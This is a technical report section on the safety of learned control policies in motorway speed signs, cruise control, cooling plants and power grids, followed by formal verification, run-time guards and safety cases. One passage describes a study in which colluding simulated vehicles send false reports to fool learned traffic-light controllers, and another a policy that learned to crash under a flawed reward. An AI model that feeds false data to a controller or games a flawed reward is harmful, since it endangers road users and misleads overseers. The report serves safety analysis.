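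## What are the risks when such policies run traffic and other control systems?

A policy that runs a motorway, a cooling plant or a power grid can affect thousands of people with one wrong choice, but its choices usually take effect more slowly than those of a policy that drives a car. The best-documented public example sets speed limits on a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. Its mistakes affect traffic only through how drivers respond to the signs, and drivers can see the traffic for themselves. The new signs have probably prevented some crashes, but the data don't show how much the learned policy contributed.

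### How the Nashville system works

Since 8 March 2024, a learned policy has set the speed limits on 67 overhead gantries along 17 miles of Interstate 24. It chooses a limit for each gantry every 30 seconds, day and night, mainly to warn drivers of slow traffic ahead so that they don't run into the back of a queue. After a year, the policy had made 70 million decisions and affected 55 million trips, according to CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*.

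All the gantries use the same network, so they share its decision boundaries, as the cars in a fleet do. For each gantry, the network receives the speed of traffic at a nearby radar sensor and the share of time that vehicles occupy the road there. It also receives the same two measurements for the next gantry upstream and the speed limit at the next gantry downstream. From these five numbers, it picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour (mph).

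Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, describe training the controller in a simulation of seven miles of the road, with eight gantries and one busy slip road. The simulation covered two hours of traffic, which was heavy in the first hour and half as heavy in the second. The reward penalised high limits in congestion, encouraged limits that fall gradually ahead of a queue, and favoured high limits on a clear road. They assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. Before letting the trained network control the signs, they tested it further in a simulation of the whole westbound route and ran it on live sensor data.

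### What the corrective rules catch

A hand-written mask removes any limit more than 10 mph above the one at the next gantry downstream, so that drivers approaching a queue see 60, 50, 40 and 30 in turn. Three more rules can change what the network picks from the remaining options:

- If it picks 30, or picks 70 in dense traffic, a speed-matching rule moves the limit closer to the measured speed of the traffic.
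- If the legal maximum at a gantry is lower than the chosen limit, the maximum applies.
- If a single gantry would show a higher limit than both its neighbours, as in 30, 60, 50, a third rule lowers it.

The table shows how often these rules stepped in during the first seven weeks, leaving out ten gantries with a special maximum.

| Direction and time | Left unchanged | Changed by speed matching | Changed by the neighbour rule |
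|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Westbound, morning peak | 93.1% | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| Eastbound, all day | 97.5% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 86.6% | 11.8% | 1.6% |

The all-day figures make the policy look better than it does at busy times, because for much of the day the road is clear and 70 is the obvious choice. In the westbound peak, the 28 gantries in the table make 3,360 decisions an hour, and the rules change about 230 of them. That count also leaves out changes made by the mask. If the mask removes the limit the network rates highest and the network picks another, the decision still counts as unchanged.

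A decision that the rules leave unchanged meets the posting requirements but may still be unsafe, because no rule checks whether a driver who obeys the sign can stop before the queue. The 10 mph step comes from a federal manual on road signs, and the traffic management centre wanted speed matching so that it could explain the limits to motorists.

The rules also leave gaps. Suppose traffic is flowing at 68 mph and the network wrongly picks 40. Speed matching acts only on 30 and 70, so the sign shows 40. The mask then holds the next gantry upstream to 50 and the one after that to 60, so a single wrong choice lowers the limit along about a mile and a half of clear road. If the network had picked 30, speed matching would have raised it to 70 as long as the radar was working. If the radar had wrongly reported 25 mph, the rule would have accepted the 30, because it relies on the same sensor as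 the network.

The mask helps more when a limit is too high. A gantry just upstream of one that correctly shows 30 can't show more than 40, whatever the network outputs. An isolated mistake is therefore more likely to make the displayed limits too low than too high, which is usually the safer error, although a needless 40 could make some drivers brake while those behind them keep going.

### Simulated traffic and real traffic

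Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and real traffic. They took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulation runs and from the morning peak on each of ten real days. They compared these 20 sets using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points in one set would have to move to match another. The simulated sets were further from the real ones than the real ones were from each other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy copes with this gap, because the rules seldom have to correct it. This is weak evidence, because the rules only correct actions that aren't allowed, and the policy could still choose badly among those that are.

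A better test is whether the signs warned drivers in time. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 276 roadside cameras to reconstruct traffic on four miles of the route over 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. Whenever a car was about to drop below 30 mph before the next gantry, the sign it had just passed should have shown 30. The learned policy got this right 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the older rule-based algorithm. Both gave false warnings in under 2% of cases.

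When the researchers judged the learned policy by its own radar data instead of camera data, its success rate appeared to be 98.0%. The radar figures are averages over 90 seconds and all lanes, which hides short slowdowns from both the policy and any test that uses the same figures. Feeding camera data to the policy, with no change to the network, raised its true success rate to 94.0% and eliminated nearly half of the missed warnings.

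The policy also reacts to unexpected congestion in under a minute on average, compared with just over two minutes for the older algorithm and more than nine in the traffic centre's records. Some staff now treat a lowered speed limit as a sign of an incident and check the cameras. This speeds up their response, but if they come to depend on it, they may also miss slowdowns that the policy fails to detect.

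### Did the learned policy reduce crashes?

The 2025 paper reports that crashes fell by 26%, but its table of crashes per month shows a more complicated pattern. For the year before the signs went live, the researchers ran old radar data through the algorithm to find when it would have lowered the speed limits.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| When limits were, or would have been, lowered | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
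| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The paper doesn't show how it got 26%, but 14 plus 12 is 26. The reasoning may be that crashes in slow traffic would also have risen by 12% without the signs. If so, 15.8 should be compared with 18.4 × 1.12, which gives a fall of just over 23%. The total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%.

The later state evaluation, the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025), gives the fall as 14%. This figure comes from the same table, so it is not a new estimate. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) repeats the figure and states in its headline that the system "led to" the reduction.

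Neither figure reflects the learned policy alone, because the older algorithm ran the signs for more than two thirds of the "year after". That year began on 20 June 2023, and the learned policy took over in March 2024.

The state evaluation also splits the record into phases and compares each with the same months in earlier years. Crashes fell by 18% in the first three months of the signs, by 1% in the next five and a half months under fixed rules, and by 16% from the launch of the learned policy to the end of 2024. The largest fall came before the learned policy launched. After the launch, rear-end collisions fell by 23%, while crashes with serious injuries rose from 27 to 30, which could easily be chance.

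The state didn't want to switch the system off because that might deprive drivers of a benefit, and it had introduced lane-closure signs and other improvements around the same time. Its evaluators say they could not reliably separate the system's effects from those of the other changes.

*Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025) has the strongest design. Gu and Han used other motorways around Nashville to predict how many crashes Interstate 24 would have had without the signs. There were 1,130 rear-end crashes, 14.0% fewer than the 1,314 predicted. They also report 18.1% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, but their table lists 34 such crashes against 29.3 predicted, a 16% rise. The reported reduction matches the table only if the 34 is a misprint for 24.

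Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier crash, fell 18% over two years, from 213 to 174. The one-year comparison in the 2025 paper had shown a 50% drop. Gu and Han also found that westbound delay per mile at peak times rose by 41.4%. Traffic grew too, so the signs may have caused only part of the increase, but an overcautious policy would produce the same pattern.

Their study covers the signs as a whole and doesn't compare the two algorithms. The state could compare them by alternating them weekly. At the learned phase's rate of about 130 recorded crashes a month, a true difference of 5% between the algorithms would take about 6,400 crashes, or four years of alternation, to reach twice its standard error. The warning test gives a result much sooner, but it measures only warnings.

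### A hundred cars that smooth traffic

In November 2022, researchers on the same motorway put a learned policy into 100 Nissan Rogues instead of changing the signs. The cars drove among ordinary traffic in the morning peak to damp the waves of braking that cause stop-and-go jams. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes the policy's development and the trial.

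The policy chose a maximum speed and one of three following gaps for the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control, rather than operating the brakes itself. The cruise control kept its distance from the vehicle ahead using its own sensors. A rule kept each requested speed between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average, and always between 20 and 73 mph. This gave the policy less control, but a bad request had to pass through a system that the manufacturer had built to avoid collisions.

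Earlier versions set the acceleration directly, and the first learned to crash in simulation. Its reward consisted only of penalties for fuel use and acceleration, and a crash ended them. Adding a bonus for each time step and a penalty for extreme gaps did not prevent the crashes. They stopped in the third version, which also counted the fuel used by the 24 vehicles behind and planned further ahead.

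The faults that appeared on the road were in the software around the network. On the first day, while five cars were testing the policy, the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car was at a standstill. The policy was meant to run only westbound, and the program checked the direction by comparing each GPS reading with the one before. In stationary traffic, slight GPS noise could reverse the result. This hand-written rule flickered in the same way as a network near its decision boundary. The team fixed it by taking a vote over the last ten readings. Later in the week, a server that supplied target speeds went offline for about ten minutes, and the next day it responded slowly or not at all.

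Vehicles close behind the test cars had steadier speeds and used less fuel than those further back. Jang and colleagues regard this as a sign that the cars smoothed traffic, but they note that nobody can know how it would have flowed without them. The comparison included only one weekday without the test cars, and the weather was bad that day. The trial shows that such a policy can run on a public road within tight limits, but it provides little evidence of how often the policy would fail.

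### False reports to traffic lights

The Nashville signs depend on the state's own radar, but some proposed traffic-light controllers would rely on reports from vehicles, which can send false ones. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021), Qu, Tang and Ma trained groups of simulated vehicles to coordinate false reports, which significantly shortened the groups' own journeys. The advantage shrank as more vehicles joined in, presumably because they were competing with one another for green lights.

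The delay that false reports cause other drivers depends on how busy the junction is. Suppose a main road gets 40 seconds of green in every minute, enough for 20 cars, and 18 arrive. False reports from the side street cause the controller to move 10 seconds of green there. Only 15 cars a minute now get through on the main road, so its queue grows by 3 every minute. After 15 minutes, 45 extra cars are waiting in a line about 300 metres long. When the false reports stop, the junction can clear only 2 extra cars a minute, so the queue takes another 22 minutes to disappear. The total delay is about 14 vehicle-hours. With 10 arrivals a minute instead of 18, the same false reports would cause no lasting queue.

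Signal cabinets commonly contain a separate monitor that stops conflicting directions from getting a green light at the same time, which makes collisions less likely. The monitor does not prevent delays, and a long queue can block the next junction or hold up an ambulance.

### Cooling and chemical plants

In 2018, DeepMind and Google announced that a system based on deep neural networks was controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it chose the settings that it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. A local control system checked these settings before applying them, and operators could take over at any time. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues later tested reinforcement learning at two other commercial sites and reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

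The time an operator has to respond depends on which part of the plant goes wrong. Suppose the servers in a hall give off 1 megawatt of heat, and 100 cubic metres of chilled water carry it away. If the policy wrongly switches off the chillers for one five-minute interval, the water warms by about 0.7°C, and the next decision can correct this. If the policy stops the fans instead, the heat stays in the room, and 5,000 cubic metres of air would warm by about 10°C a minute, ignoring what the walls and equipment absorb. Five minutes between decisions is far too long in that case, and the servers need an automatic cut-out that doesn't wait for the policy or an operator.

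Chemical plants can be slow in the same way. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement learning algorithm run a distillation column for 35 days, adjusting valves to keep liquid levels and product quality steady. The algorithm used a simpler function than a deep network, so its success isn't direct evidence about deep reinforcement learning. A wrong valve setting in such a plant first changes a liquid level, then the composition of the product, and then what the next unit receives. A level alarm can alert operators before the later changes occur, if the level sensor is accurate.

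### Power grids

Power grids leave less room for error, because electricity shifts to other lines almost at once when a line goes out of service. Suppose three identical lines, each rated for 100 megawatts, share a load of 240. A policy disconnects one of them to reduce losses, so the other two now carry 120 each, a fifth more than their rating. They heat up and sag over several minutes, during which operators can prevent a collapse by reconnecting the first line or cutting demand by 40 megawatts. If one of the two lines touches a tree or its protection disconnects it, the last line must carry all 240 and soon fails as well.

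Learned policies have already come close to running real control systems. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype in the control centre of the grid company in Jiangsu, China. The prototype exchanged data with the centre's software every five minutes and proposed ways to regulate voltage and reduce losses. The French grid operator RTE has tested robustness in a public contest. In one part of the 2020 edition, policies had to keep a simulated grid of 36 substations running while an opponent disconnected lines. This tested resistance to damaged equipment but not to false measurements.

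Operators can act in the minutes before a cascade only if they know something is wrong. On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed in a control room in Ohio, and the staff didn't realise power lines were failing. About an hour after the first major line failed, a cascade lasting a few minutes cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. No learned policy was involved, but one that received the same incomplete information would have had no better basis for acting than the staff did.

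## Can proofs or run-time guards keep a weak policy safe?

Proofs and run-time guards can both prevent some of the failures that tests miss, but they depend on assumptions that may not hold on the road. A proof can show that a network never picks a given wrong action anywhere in a stated range of inputs. Proofs about single decisions are now possible for some very large networks, but proofs about a continuous stretch of driving are limited to small networks and a few seconds. A run-time guard is a separate component that checks the policy's action and can replace it. It works with a network of any size, but it needs correct information and has to step in early enough.

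### Proving that an action cannot flip

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a given set. A test checks one reading at a time, so testing cannot cover the infinitely many readings between 29 and 31 metres. Verification covers them all by calculating with the whole range at once.

Suppose a braking policy has one input, the range reading r in metres, and two neurons:

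h₁ = max(0, r − 29) and h₂ = max(0, r − 30).

Both are ReLUs, a widely used type of neuron that outputs zero until its input becomes positive. Let D again be the Q-value of braking minus the Q-value of keeping speed, with

D = 3 − 2h₁ + 1.5h₂.

A stopped vehicle is 30 metres away. At that reading D is 1, so the car brakes. Could a sensor error of up to 1 metre change that action?

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. For readings from 29 to 31, h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1. The lowest D within these bounds combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which gives 3 − 4 + 0 = −1. This result is inconclusive, because no single reading makes h₁ equal to 2 and h₂ equal to 0.

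Splitting the range tightens the bounds. Between 29 and 30 metres, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 1, so D is at least 1. We can cut the rest into four pieces of 25 centimetres. In the last piece, h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at least 0.75, so D is at least 3 − 4 + 1.125 = 0.125. The other three pieces have higher bounds, which proves that D is positive and the policy brakes at every reading in the range. This proof took five pieces for one input, but cutting each of fifteen inputs into five would give about 30 billion pieces.

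An exact solver splits the problem by which neurons are on, instead of splitting the range. Once we fix whether each neuron is on or off, D is a straight line, and its lowest value lies at one end. With only h₁ on, D = 61 − 2r, which falls to 1 at 30 metres. With both on, D = 16 − 0.5r, which falls to 0.5 at 31 metres. D stays positive, so the action can't flip. If the sensor can be wrong by 3 metres, however, the range includes 32 metres, where the second line reaches zero, and 33 metres, where it falls to −0.5. The solver then returns r = 33 as a counterexample, a specific reading at which the car keeps its speed.

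A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Its solver delays deciding whether each neuron is on or off. It allows temporary violations of the on/off rule, repairs them one by one, and tries the on and off cases separately only for neurons that repeatedly need repair. Once it had fixed about 10% of the neurons as on or off, the bounds often determined the rest.

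### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tried their solver on neural networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that has since become the standard test case. The system's designers had computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes, without using deep reinforcement learning. Each network has 300 neurons and uses the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, plus both aircraft's speeds, to score five options: no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

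Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output "no conflict" in a defined set of situations with the other aircraft directly ahead. For another network, an 11-hour search found an input where its advice differed from the table's. They also repeated the proof with different radii to find upper and lower bounds on how far particular inputs could change before the advice changed. For one input, a change within a radius of 0.05 could alter the advice, but no change within 0.025 could.

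Such proofs have become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three of the thirteen tools entered could determine whether each of 186 standard properties of these networks holds, with a limit of 116 seconds per property. Of these properties, 139 hold and 47 don't. The best tools now bound each neuron with sloping lines instead of fixed numbers, which preserves some of the connection between neurons that the simple method loses.

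The winning tool also proved all 18 properties set for an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of these allowed only one pixel to change. A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. For three much smaller networks that classify traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the winner found counterexamples to 36.

### How much of the input space is unsafe?

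A counterexample shows that an unsafe input exists, but not how common such inputs are. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) used verification to measure what share of the input space is unsafe. Their tool splits the space into pieces, tries to prove each piece safe or unsafe, splits the undecided ones again, and adds up the unsafe volume.

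Corsi and colleagues first trained policies to cross a grid with obstacles. Four sensors reported whether a neighbouring cell was blocked, and the policy was never supposed to move towards a blocked cell. Its position reading could be off by up to half a cell. They selected 25 policies that had no collisions in about 120,000 actions each. Verification found unsafe inputs in all 25. These made up between 0.05% and 0.09% of the input space on average, depending on the training run. When they tested the policies near those inputs, collision rates rose to between 1% and 2%.

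The unsafe share differs from the failure rate, which also depends on how often a policy reaches its unsafe inputs. If a policy's inputs had been spread evenly over the space, a share of 0.05% would have meant about 60 unsafe actions in 120,000. Even if only a tenth of the actions took place next to an obstacle, there would have been about six. The policies had none, so they evidently seldom reach their unsafe inputs in ordinary runs. Testers can use the measurement to decide where to look.

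The same pattern was stronger in a simulated wheeled robot with 15 distance readings. The robot collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary tests and in 17% to 23% of tests near the unsafe inputs of the policy controlling it. With the other four policies, it collided no more than usual near one policy's unsafe inputs. This is some evidence that separately trained networks could back each other up. By contrast, Korkmaz found that policies in Atari games shared sensitive directions.

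Unsafe regions also moved between snapshots taken late in training, so retraining may shift a failure region instead of removing it. A developer would have to repeat the proof for every software version. Enlarging the network from two layers of 32 neurons to six layers of 256 roughly doubled the unsafe share on the grid and nearly tripled it for the robot.

### From one decision to a whole drive

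A policy can satisfy a property of its individual decisions and still crash. The policy that starts to brake at 35 metres when it needs to start at 40 could be proved to always brake below 35. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) shows that the networks are unsafe by checking them together with the aircraft's motion, although many properties of their individual decisions hold.

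To prove that a whole approach is safe, a tool begins with the full range of starting states. It bounds the actions the network could choose, uses the equations of motion to bound the states that could follow, and repeats this for every decision. Each range is slightly too wide, and the excess carries into the next step. If every decision made the range another 10% too wide, at ten decisions per second it would be 117 times its true width after 5 seconds and nearly 14,000 times after 10.

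Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools on twelve such tasks. The networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | Network | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 seconds | Proved by all four tools |
| Steadying a cart on a spring | 3 hidden layers | 20 seconds | Proved by three tools |
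| Robot avoiding an obstacle, trained by reinforcement learning | 2 hidden layers of 64 | 6 seconds | Proved by two tools |
| Spacecraft docking, trained by reinforcement learning | 2 hidden layers of 256 | 40 seconds | Not proved |

In the cruise-control task, the car travels at about 30 metres per second, between 79 and 100 metres behind a car that suddenly slows. Each tool proved in less than 4 seconds that the gap stays above the required distance. For the spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable, but the computed ranges grew until they were useless. One tool succeeded after halving the range of starting speeds. Robust training can make a proof easier. For a robustly trained version of the obstacle-avoiding robot, one tool took 2 seconds instead of 412.

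The 2025 competition used the same twelve tasks, and the tools that returned in 2026 proved essentially the same ones in both years. Some ran faster in 2026, but the limits on network size and time span did not change.

*Vancomycert* (2026) describes a method called VerSAILLE that avoids the time limit by starting from a rule that a proof assistant has shown to be safe for unlimited time. For the braking car, the rule could be that it may keep its speed only if it could still stop after the next decision. A verifier then checks whether the network ever breaks this rule. If it never does, the car is safe for as long as the rule's assumptions hold, and nobody has to follow the ranges step by step. VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance. For a car in traffic, someone would first have to find a rule that covers everything other road users might do.

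### What a proof takes for granted

The property being checked may be the wrong one. Katz and colleagues checked that the advice "no conflict" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The property failed for 35 of the 36 networks with reported results. They later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A property can also leave out the dangerous case, and proving it would then produce no counterexample to reveal the mistake.

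The model of the world matters just as much. In one task from Sasaki and colleagues' comparison, two aircraft approach each other and a network advises the pilot whether to climb or descend. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the tools prove that it avoids a near-collision over ten decisions if the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, but the same network fails if the pilot always picks the worst one.

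Safety properties are hard to even write down for controllers that use cameras, because nobody can express "a pedestrian is visible" as a range of pixel values. Some researchers prove that small movements of the camera don't change the output. In one set of such questions, the best tools settled 99 of 100. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a car's camera shakes far more. Another approach attaches an image-generating network to the controller, so the input is the vehicle's position instead of the picture. The proof then covers only the pictures that the generator can produce.

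Verification tools also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so only once. Most tools also model exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of a neuron whose output never falls as its input rises in exact arithmetic, but can fall when a computer calculates it with 32-bit numbers. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that can be checked separately.

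### Shields and barrier functions

A run-time guard checks each action before it is carried out, so it needs no proof about the network. A shield is a guard that uses a model of how the system moves. Before deployment, its designer marks every collision as unsafe, then marks every state from which all available actions lead to an unsafe state, and repeats this second step until it marks no new states. During operation, the shield blocks any action that would lead to an unsafe state.

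The car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop, and keeping its speed for one decision uses 2 metres. With 43 metres left, the shield lets it keep its speed, because 41 would remain. With 41 metres left, only 39 would remain, so the shield blocks the action and brakes. A wrong Q-value can't override this check. But the marked set grows quickly with the number of variables, just like a table of Q-values, so shields of this kind suit small models. The mask on the Nashville signs works similarly, though it enforces a rule about displayed limits rather than a stopping distance.

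A control barrier function replaces the table with a formula. It assigns each state a number h that is positive where the system has room to spare, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative beyond it. The guard permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. At the edge, where h is zero, the action must not reduce h any further. Away from the edge h may fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero.

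For the car, let h be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, d − v²/10, and let α be 1 per second. Keeping a constant speed reduces h by 20 metres each second, while full braking at 5 metres per second squared leaves h unchanged. At 60 metres, h is 20, the lowest value at which the car may keep its speed. At 50 metres, h is 10, and the car must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more. At 40 metres, it must brake fully. The guard normally picks the permitted action closest to the policy's choice, so it intervenes gradually.

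The formula works only if every safe state has at least one action that satisfies it, and finding such a function is hard for complicated systems. Some researchers therefore train a network as a safety certificate of this general kind and then verify it. The 2026 competition included twelve questions about such certificates, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all twelve questions, and half of the certificates failed.

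### Trusted backups and safe distances

The Simplex arrangement uses two controllers. A complex one, here the policy, normally runs the system. A simple one, which engineers can analyse fully, takes over when the system is about to leave the region from which the simple controller can keep it safe. Zhao and colleagues suggested that an assessor's initial confidence in a car could come from a backup of this kind.

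A car's backup might stop the car in its lane, which is reasonable behind a stopped lorry but dangerous on a level crossing. Pulling over after a crash, as the Cruise car did in San Francisco, is sensible only if nobody is trapped under the car. An aircraft can't stop, so its backup has to keep it flying. Handing control back to the policy is also risky, because the policy may take over in a state that was rare in its training, as happened with Lan and colleagues' robots.

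Responsibility-sensitive safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, gives formulas for the distances a car should keep. Behind another car, the minimum is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the car's own speed and w the speed of the car ahead. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at a during a reaction time ρ and then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than B.

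Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. During the reaction time, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 44.1 metres to stop, while the car ahead needs 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 10.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

The minimum distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 while the car ahead still manages 8, the minimum doubles to about 59 metres. A guard that enforces 29 metres would then permit a collision even if it applied its formula correctly. The car ahead might also hit something and stop faster than it could by braking. The scheme aims to ensure that a car doesn't cause crashes, but the car can still be in a crash it didn't cause.

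### Waymo's validation layer

The best-known guard on public roads is Waymo's separate layer that checks planned paths. In its account of lessons from 200 million miles, Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop" against any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer is itself based on AI techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

Waymo's layer is learned, so it is not the simple, fully analysable backup of the Simplex arrangement. There is a good reason to use learning here, since a formula can check a stopping distance, but judging whether a bus is about to let children off takes perception and some understanding of the scene. However, a learned guard can have failure regions of its own, and Waymo has not published how often the layer intervenes, how often it is wrong, or what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

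The layer's independence is also uncertain. Waymo says that one component of its main AI model, the World Decoder, predicts what other road users will do and generates both the car's paths and signals for validating them. The networks in the car mirror this structure. If the component wrongly predicts that a cyclist will stop, it might produce a dangerous path together with signals that make the path look safe. Waymo doesn't report such a case, and the layer may well use other information too.

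In the school-bus incidents, a guard may have missed the same thing the driving software missed. Waymo hasn't said whether the layer was running in those cars, but if it was, it failed to stop them from breaking a traffic law. In the January 2026 case, a layer that accepted the remote assistant's wrong answer would not have detected a violation.

### When guard and policy share an error

The same shield fails to prevent a crash if its range sensor reads 3 metres too long. At a true distance of 41 metres the reading is 44, so the shield calculates that 42 metres will remain after the next decision and lets the car keep its speed. It steps in only when the reading falls below 42, which means a true distance of less than 39 metres. The car then hits the obstacle at 3 metres per second or more. The shield's logic is correct, but it uses the same sensor as the policy, so the error affects both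 at once.

A developer who knows that the sensor can be wrong by 3 metres can subtract 3 from every reading before the shield uses it. The shield then steps in at a true distance of 42 metres even when the sensor overestimates the distance, and the car stops in time. Subtracting a margin doesn't help if the perception system misses the obstacle completely.

A second sensor can help only to the extent that it fails at different times from the first. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss one obstacle in a million. If a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss, both miss about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

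The guard also has to act before the last safe moment. If it takes half a second to detect a problem and apply the brakes, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers another 10 metres in that time. A shield that doesn't allow for this delay would start braking with about 30 metres left instead of 40, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 10 metres per second (36 km/h).

### The cost of needless interventions

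Larger allowances and earlier interventions protect against missed dangers, but they also make the guard act when nothing is wrong. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and a guard in the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared for an obstacle that isn't there. The driver behind brakes equally hard one second later, when the front car is already 8 metres per second slower. The gap closes before either car has stopped, and the rear car hits the front one at that relative speed (29 km/h).

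Whether the guard is worth having depends on how often this happens. A guard that prevents one serious collision every 10 million miles but brakes hard without cause every 10,000 miles makes 1,000 needless stops for each collision it prevents. It does more harm than good if more than one in 1,000 of those stops leads to an equally serious crash. A developer can't work this out from the prevented collisions alone, and tests on an empty track would miss the harm because no vehicle is following.

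Developers can reduce needless interventions by making the guard wait for confirmation, but the wait uses up stopping distance, as Uber's one-second delay before hard braking did in Tempe.

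## What would assurance have to show before deployment?

Before deployment, a developer should be able to show how often the system is likely to fail in use, and that someone would quickly notice if that estimate was wrong. The usual format is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators increasingly want safety cases, but the vehicle rules of the UN, the EU, Britain and the United States cover the car as a whole, and none includes a test for thin margins in a learned policy.

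### A safety case for a lane-change policy

Suppose a car drives itself on motorways. Every half-second, a learned policy chooses whether to stay in lane, move left or move right, and conventional software does the steering and braking. A guard with its own rear radar cancels any lane change that would put the car too close in front of another vehicle.

The gap a car needs to change lanes safely depends on the closing speed. Suppose a vehicle behind it in the next lane is travelling 10 metres per second faster than the car, and its driver reacts after one second and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The vehicle gets 10 metres closer before it brakes and another 10² ÷ (2 × 3), or about 17 metres, closer while it brakes, so the lane change is safe only if the gap is more than about 27 metres. If the sensor measures the closing speed as 7 metres per second, the same calculation gives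 only about 15 metres.

The safety case for this policy is a chain of eight claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The operational design domain is defined and enforced: dry motorways without roadworks | Tests and logs in which the car recognises rain and roadworks in time and stops changing lanes | A lane change inside a roadworks zone |
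| The developer has listed the hazards and set a tolerable rate for each | A list that outsiders have reviewed, with limits fixed before testing | A crash of a kind not on the list, or a limit relaxed after the results |
| The simulator is accurate near the decision boundary | Measurements of real sensor errors and real drivers' reactions at gaps of about 15 to 40 metres | Larger errors in closing speed on the road than in the simulator |
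| The directed search has gone on long enough | Recovery of deliberately planted faults, and agreement between different search methods | A new kind of failure in later random tests |
| The remaining failure rate is below the limit | Enough fresh tests of the final version, weighted by how often each situation arises | More failures than the limit allows |
| The guard is independent and effective | A low miss rate on unsafe lane changes that the policy itself chose | A single cause that misleads both policy and guard |
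| Monitoring would reveal a missed weakness | A trial in which a planted weakness raises an alarm within a set number of lane changes | A dangerous pattern that outsiders notice first |
| The developer reassesses every update | Repeated tests and proofs for each release | A change in one component that makes another behave differently without triggering new tests |

After a defeating finding, the argument no longer supports releasing the car until the developer has explained the finding or repaired its cause, although the finding doesn't prove that the car is unsafe. Most of the claims also depend on other claims. For example, a failure rate measured in simulation is only as reliable as the simulator.

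The simulator needs to be accurate mainly where an error could change the policy's choice. Misplacing a vehicle 200 metres behind by 5 metres won't change that choice, but at a gap of 27 metres the same error can make the difference between a safe lane change and an unsafe one. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in an online database of vehicle regulations, describes a proposed amendment to the UN's global rules that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For a learned policy, the most useful part of such a document would be its account of the simulator's errors near the decision boundary.

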